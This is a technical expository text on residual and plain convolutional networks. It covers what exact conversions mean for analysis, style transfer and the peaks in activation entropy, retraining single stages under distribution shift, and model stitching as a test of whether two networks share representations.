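A residual network and its exact plain conversion give the same output for every image, but some methods of analysis would give different results for the two. Setting the weights of a layer in a residual branch to zero leaves the shortcut intact. Doing the same in the converted network also erases the copy of the input that replaces the shortcut, so the prediction will probably fail. The tolerance of residual networks to deletion therefore depends partly on how the layers are arranged, and not only on the function the network computes.

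Relevance propagation can also give different results for the original and converted networks, even though they compute the same function. In the earlier example, where the shortcut carries 6 and the branch adds −2, the rule that counts only positive values gives the branch no relevance. But if the −2 comes from two inner channels that contribute 3 and −5, the converted network feeds these channels and the copy into the same convolution. The rule then applies to 6, 3 and −5 separately, and the first inner channel receives a third of the relevance. The finding that the branch played no part therefore reflects how the network is implemented, not the function it computes.

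The two exact conversions, RepVGG's and Meng and colleagues', leave the activations between blocks unchanged. Findings about what the network represents at those points still hold after conversion, but findings about how a block's computation is split between branch and shortcut may not. A simple check is to run the same analysis on both versions of a network, because any difference in the results must come from how the layers are arranged.

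## Reusing features, retraining one block and joining networks

People also reuse parts of trained networks by applying a frozen network's activations to another task, retraining one part for a different kind of image, or joining the front of one network to the back of another. If a part has a function of its own, it should keep working when the images, the task or the neighbouring layers change.

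### Frozen features and style transfer

After Simonyan and Zisserman released VGG's weights, other researchers began using them for tasks unrelated to ImageNet's classes. For example, programs that sharpen, restore or generate images often compare two images by their activations in a pretrained network, because this matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does.

The best-known use is style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. In the method of Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, the network's weights stay fixed and gradient descent changes the pixels of the picture, usually starting from the photograph. One part of the loss keeps the activations at a chosen layer close to those of the photograph, which preserves the content. The other part compares Gram matrices with those of the painting. If F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k, the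 Gram matrix of a layer is

G_ij = Σ F_ik · F_jk, summed over all positions k

Suppose two channels have activations of 1, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 1 at three positions. Then G₁₁ = 1 + 4 = 5, G₂₂ = 4 + 1 = 5 and G₁₂ = 2 · 2 = 4. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both channels doesn't change these values. So the matrix records which channels are active together but not where in the picture, which is roughly what people mean by style.

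Style transfer works much better with VGG than with residual networks, although residual networks are better classifiers. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) compared VGG-19 with ResNet-50, using both trained and random weights, and traced most of the difference to the shortcuts. VGG gave good results even with random weights, so its architecture mattered more than what it had learned. ResNet-50 with random weights failed completely. Removing its shortcuts brought it much closer to VGG, and a few more changes, such as adding max-pooling, narrowed the gap further. Putting shortcuts back into this last version gave the worst pictures of all.

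To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured how evenly the activations in a layer are spread. They turned the N activations into probabilities p with softmax and computed the normalised entropy

H = −(1 / log N) · Σ p log p

which is 1 if all activations are equal and close to 0 if one dominates. Four activations of 1 have an entropy of 1. If one of them rises to 10, the entropy drops to about 0.003. In untrained networks with shortcuts, the largest activation grew and the entropy fell from stage to stage. Without shortcuts, the entropy stayed high.

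Peaks are harmful because the style loss squares the differences between Gram matrices. If one entry is 100 and another is 1, a 10% error gives a squared error of 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Gradient descent therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and has little effect on the others.

Shortcuts favour peaks because the stream is never negative after a block's final ReLU, so any positive branch output adds to it. Only a large negative output can bring a high activation down, and Wang and colleagues suspect that producing one tends to raise other channels. Their evidence for this mechanism is thin because they tracked only a small random sample of activations. They also tried taking the shortcut from before the previous ReLU, which should make peaks less likely, but this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 62%. Pre-activation blocks also add numbers that can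 be negative, without such a loss of accuracy, so some other detail of the modified block probably caused the drop.

Their solution leaves the network alone and passes the activations through softmax before computing the losses. Thirty people each judged ten pairs of pictures, choosing the one closer to the style image:

| Comparison | Preferred the second, trained weights | Preferred the second, random weights |
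|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, without and with smoothing | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Inception-v3, without and with smoothing | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19, without and with smoothing | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| VGG-19 without smoothing, ResNet-50 with it | 66.7% | 76.7% |

Smoothing helped the residual and Inception networks a great deal and VGG very little. People judged only the resemblance to the style image, so these figures do not measure how well the photograph's content survived. The explanation based on peaks may be incomplete, because Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying all activations by a small constant also worked, and this leaves a peak just as high relative to its neighbours. A constant of 0.1 divides the content loss by 100 and the style loss by 10,000, so part of the benefit may come from a different balance between the two losses.

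Low entropy does not make features worse for every purpose. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) used activations to predict which of two distorted image patches people would find more similar to the original. If four out of five people choose the same patch as the network, the network scores 80 for that example. People often disagree, so the highest possible average is 73.9. An untrained network scored 64.3.

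Kumar and colleagues trained residual networks of up to 50 layers without shortcuts. The entropy rose at every depth, most in the 50-layer network, but the scores did not improve. The amount of training mattered more. A standard 50-layer residual network scored 68.2 after full training and 69.7 if they stopped training within the first few epochs, when it was a much worse classifier.

The two studies are compatible because ranking small distortions is a different task from copying a painter's brushstrokes. Together they suggest that shortcuts make features less suitable for one particular loss, rather than less useful in general. VGG scored 67.0 for perceptual similarity, slightly below the 67.6 of a 200-layer residual network.

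### Retraining one part of a network

Frozen features are less useful when the new images differ systematically from the old ones, for instance because a camera adds noise. Practitioners usually retrain the last few layers and keep the early ones, assuming that early features are general. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one part of a network while freezing the rest, and found that the best part to retrain depends on what has changed. They call the parts blocks, but each is a whole stage with several residual blocks, so the experiments do not test single residual blocks.

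In the clearest test, they trained a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the weights of one part, and then retrained one part at a time. The table gives the accuracy after retraining:

| Retrained part | Noise in stage 1 | Noise in stage 2 | Noise in stage 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Stage 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
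| Stage 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged stage always works, but retraining another stage usually cannot make up for the damage. However, retraining stage 3 repairs a damaged last layer as well as retraining the last layer does, probably because stage 3 can learn to produce activations that the noisy last layer classifies correctly. Retraining everything is clearly worse only when the damage is in stage 1.

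Lee and colleagues then tried seven realistic changes, retraining on a small number of labelled examples:

| What changed | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Everything | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur and so on | first stage | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet images corrupted | first stage | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| New subtypes within each class (Living-17) | middle stage | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
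| New subtypes within each class (Entity-30) | middle stage | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 labels in reverse order | last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Bird type no longer tied to background (Waterbirds) | last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| Hair colour no longer tied to gender (CelebA) | last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Retraining a single part can be enough when the labels are reversed, so that class 0 becomes class 9 and so on, because the features are still right and only the rows of the last weight matrix have to be swapped. Retraining everything on a small sample also changes layers that were already correct, and the result is 8 points worse. In the other cases, retraining one part gains less, between 0.4 and 4 points. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this advantage shrank as Lee and colleagues supplied more examples.

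A toy network that computes v · ReLU(b·x) shows why it matters which layer is retrained. Let v = b = 1, and let all inputs be positive. If the new images are negatives of the old, so that x becomes −x, ReLU always outputs 0. Changing v has no effect, but setting b = −1 restores the old outputs. If instead the images stay the same and the correct outputs change sign, setting v = −1 gives the correct outputs. Changing b can't do this while v stays at 1, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Lee and colleagues prove similar results for two-layer networks in general.

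The choice of which layers to retrain matters even more without labels. One method adapts a network by making its predictions for altered copies of each new image more consistent and confident. When Lee and colleagues applied it to corrupted ImageNet images and kept the changes from one image to the next, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% if they adapted all the weights, but rose to 49.0% if they adapted only the first stage.

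Trying every stage in turn takes several training runs. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues compute a ratio for each group of weights,

relative gradient = length of the gradient / length of the weights

and give groups with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. A gradient of length 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.1 for weights of length 3 and 0.01 for weights of length 30. On the seven realistic changes, this did at least as well as retraining everything equally, but usually not as well as trying every stage. In the noise test it reached 92.0% or more wherever the damage was. A second criterion, which freezes groups whose gradients vary too much from image to image, reached only 17.3% on the reversed labels.

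For changes designed to affect only the pixels or only the classes, these results are roughly a map of functions, with pixels handled in the first stage and classes in the last layer. Natural changes fit this pattern less well. In a CLIP vision transformer, retraining only the layer that takes in the pixels worked best for medical images from a new hospital (95.6%, against 92.3% for retraining everything). For satellite photographs from new regions, retraining the last three blocks worked best (44.9% against 38.9%). Such tests find where a correction is easiest to learn from a few examples, which, as with editing, need not be where the network computes the feature in question.

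### Joining two networks

Stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another. If the two networks have the same design, the shapes match, but connecting them directly fails because each training run arranges its features differently. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) measured the cross-entropy between such a hybrid's predictions and those of the network that supplied its last part. It averaged 4.69 for 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, much worse than the ln 10 = 2.30 that would result from giving all ten classes equal probability.

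A stitching layer, usually a 1×1 convolution, translates the activations between the two parts, and only its weights change during training. If the front outputs edges in channel 1 and colours in channel 2, but the back was trained on the opposite order, a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps them. In a plain network, the next convolution can absorb the stitching layer almost exactly. In a residual network, the next block's shortcut also carries the translated activations, so absorbing the layer would mean replacing an identity shortcut with a projection.

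Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Their hybrids, which they called "Franken-CNNs", often came close to the accuracy of the original networks. Joins at early layers could work even when the front came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether good networks learn the same features. They measured the stitching penalty,

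penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplied the back

The penalty is the stitched network's error minus the original's, so if the original has an error of 6% and the stitched network 8%, the penalty is 2 points. The joins in residual networks were only between blocks. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights and training samples, the penalty was at most about 3 points at any depth. On ImageNet, joining the fronts of 50-layer networks that had learned their features without labels to the back of a normally trained one gave a penalty of at most about 5 points.

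Bansal and colleagues joined a front trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images to a back trained on 10,000, and the stitched network had a lower error than the back's original network. Fronts with more channels or more training time gave similar gains. The first half of a network's layers was still as good as that of a standard network when half of the training labels were random, or when the network had learned only to separate animals from objects.

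Stitching had suggested that the middle layers of an 18-layer residual network need more data than those at either end, so Bansal and colleagues trained about half of the layers, at the two ends, on only 5,000 images. They then froze those layers and trained the rest on the full dataset. The finished network was within two or three points of a normally trained one.

Two networks can often be stitched together successfully even when their CKA similarity is low. CKA between a network trained without labels and a standard one varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Irrelevant channels lower CKA, but a stitching layer can give them a weight of zero.

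A stitching layer might learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues also tried front sections with random weights. The penalty was low after the first few layers, as expected if these keep most of the information in the image, but high after later layers. They concluded that the stitching layer was translating features rather than learning them.

### Stitches that do more than translate

There are two main ways to train the stitching layer, and they can give very different results. Bansal and colleagues used task loss matching, which adjusts the stitch until the final predictions are correct. Direct matching ignores the predictions. It runs the same images through both networks and chooses the matrix M that minimises

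‖AM − B‖

where each row of A holds the front's activations at one position and the same row of B holds the activations the second network would have had there. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent.

Suppose the second network predicts "cat" if an activation exceeds 5, and normally produces 6 for cats and 4 for dogs. The front produces 2 for cats and 1 for dogs. Direct matching finds 2a + 2, which gives exactly 6 and 4. Task loss matching might find 100a − 145, which gives 55 and −45. The predictions are still correct, and the network would be more confident in them, but the second half now receives values it has never received before.

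Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on several convolutional networks. In 20-layer residual networks, task loss matching gave nearly the original accuracy except after the first convolution, where it gave about 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching worked well at some layers and failed badly at others. The extra accuracy from task loss matching may come from the freedom that the cat and dog example illustrates, so it is not necessarily an argument for training on the task.

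The first problematic result came from joining layers at different depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found unexpectedly high accuracy in small residual networks, even when they connected late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another. This should not work if early and late layers do different jobs.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, set the method two basic tests. In the first, they stitched the blocks of a network to each other, and every block should have matched itself best. In the second, they stitched networks with different starting weights, and each block should have matched the one in the same position. The table shows how often this happened in ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time:

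| Measure of similarity | Block matched itself | Block matched its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task loss matching | 63.8% | 35.3% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 66.4% |
| CKA | 100% | 96.1% |

Task loss matching sometimes rated another block as a better match for a given block than the block itself. Part of this failure may be harmless, because tiny random differences decide the ranking when almost every stitch reaches nearly full accuracy. But because nearly every stitch works, the measure can't be used to distinguish blocks.

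Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the stitched activations were normal for the second network. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate its usual activations from those produced by unrelated images. After task loss matching, the detector often separated the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the predictions were accurate. This sometimes happened even when a block was stitched to itself and training started from a stitch that changed nothing. When direct matching gave high accuracy, though, the activations also looked normal.

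### Joining networks that use different evidence

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can join networks that have nothing relevant in common. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour. One network had learned to recognise the digits by shape and ignore colour, while another had learned only the colours. They joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the shape network, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone, wherever they joined the two.

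The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares. The back came from a network that had learned to classify grey digits with 99.0% accuracy. When joined to the colour front, the back classified 100% of the squares correctly.

In a further test, they replaced the front layers with clustered noise. They created ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. A stitching layer could convert these copies into activations that the digit network classified correctly. They also joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained to recognise birdsong.

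The clustered noise explains why Bansal and colleagues' control with random weights was not enough. The deeper layers of an untrained network don't separate the classes, so a stitch has little class information to use. If the front layers do separate the classes, whatever features they use, the stitch only has to map each cluster to something that the back layers label correctly. The same reasoning may explain why late layers fit onto early ones, since the late layers of a good classifier have already grouped the images by class.

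Direct matching does not fully solve this problem. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compared it with task-based methods and with a new one, functional latent alignment. The new method trains the stitch to reproduce the second network's activations at the join and at every later layer up to the one before the classifier. Its loss is the average over these layers of

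‖stitched activations − original activations‖ / ‖original activations‖

If the original activations at a layer are (3, 4) and the stitched ones are (3, 3), that layer contributes 1/5 = 0.2. Direct matching treats all errors at the join alike, even those that would have no effect on later layers. Functional latent alignment penalises an error more if it grows on the way to the output.

To test the methods, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured pixel that indicated the class. This network performed only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. They stitched its front to the back of a normal network, using images with the pixel. All the methods, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, gave high similarity scores for the two networks at the deeper layers. In the training images, the pixel always matches the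 object's class, so a stitch can predict the normal network's activations from the pixel alone.

Their remedy is to train the stitch on images that reveal which features don't affect the front's activations. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the front's activations almost match those for the original. The stitch must then reproduce the second network's response to this artificial image. If the front responds to only one pixel, the rest of the image can remain noise, and the second network will not detect an object in it. The stitch then learns the wrong mapping, and agreement on ordinary test images falls. With this training, the similarity between the pixel network and the normal one quickly dropped to chance level. The remedy worked with direct matching, functional latent alignment and a version of task loss matching that imitates the second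 network's predictions.

The new test may be too strict. Ordinary networks can respond oddly to artificial images, so two networks might respond differently to them even if they use much the same features in photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the greatest similarity between networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, which fits this concern. They also acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking any of the methods.

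### What a working stitch says about interchangeable parts

A working stitch shows that the front's output separates the classes well enough for the task, and that a linear transformation can convert it into a form the back can use. That may be enough for someone who wants to use the combined network on similar images. But a colour-based front joined to a shape-based back will fail when the colours change, and measuring the stitched network's accuracy on the original kind of image will not reveal this.

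The strongest evidence for shared features comes from stitches that pass stricter tests. Direct matching between corresponding blocks often preserves accuracy and produces normal activations, which is hard to explain unless the two networks represent many of the same things at that depth. A failed stitch is some evidence against shared features, but training may have missed a good translation. Csiszárik and colleagues found that some random starting points for the stitching layer led to poor results, while starting from the direct-matching solution worked reliably.

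These experiments all replace everything before the join, rather than a single block in the middle of a network. The new front therefore only has to produce output that the remaining layers can use, however it divides the work among its own blocks. Transplanting one residual branch would require a stitching layer to translate its input and another to translate its output, while the host network's shortcut carried the original stream past it. Bansal and colleagues suggest inserting intermediate layers in this way as a possible extension. Success would be more direct evidence that a block is a unit of function, provided that the stitching layers did not perform the block's computation themselves.

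### Building new networks from old ones

Stitching also has a practical use that does not depend on whether the networks share features. Developers often publish a design in a few fixed sizes, which may be too slow for a particular device or smaller than it could run. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) creates intermediate sizes by joining the published versions. A hybrid can start with the early blocks of a small network and finish with the later blocks of a large one. It is almost as fast as the small network if the join is near the end, and almost as accurate as the large one if the join is near the beginning. A device can switch between joins while running, for example to save power.

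Pan and colleagues worked out several rules for choosing the joins:

- The networks should have learned from the same kind of images.
- The smaller network should supply the front, so that the number of channels grows with depth as it does in most designs.
- Only networks of neighbouring sizes should be joined. For three sizes of a vision transformer called DeiT, this leaves 71 hybrids instead of 732.
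- Neighbouring blocks can share a stitching layer, because their activations tend to be similar.

Pan and colleagues calculated each stitching layer by direct matching, which took a few seconds and a few hundred images. The hybrids were still unreliable, so a short period of ordinary training followed. This produced a single network that covers the range between the published sizes, and its accuracy rises fairly smoothly as computation increases. It needed 22 times less training and storage than training each DeiT hybrid separately from scratch. With Swin Transformers, 50 epochs on ImageNet produced a network that they compare with 200 separate models in a public collection.

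The method also works for convolutional networks, but it requires further training, which suggests that the parts are not interchangeable without it. Balogh and Jelasity add that success in such applications does not necessarily mean that the original networks had similar representations.
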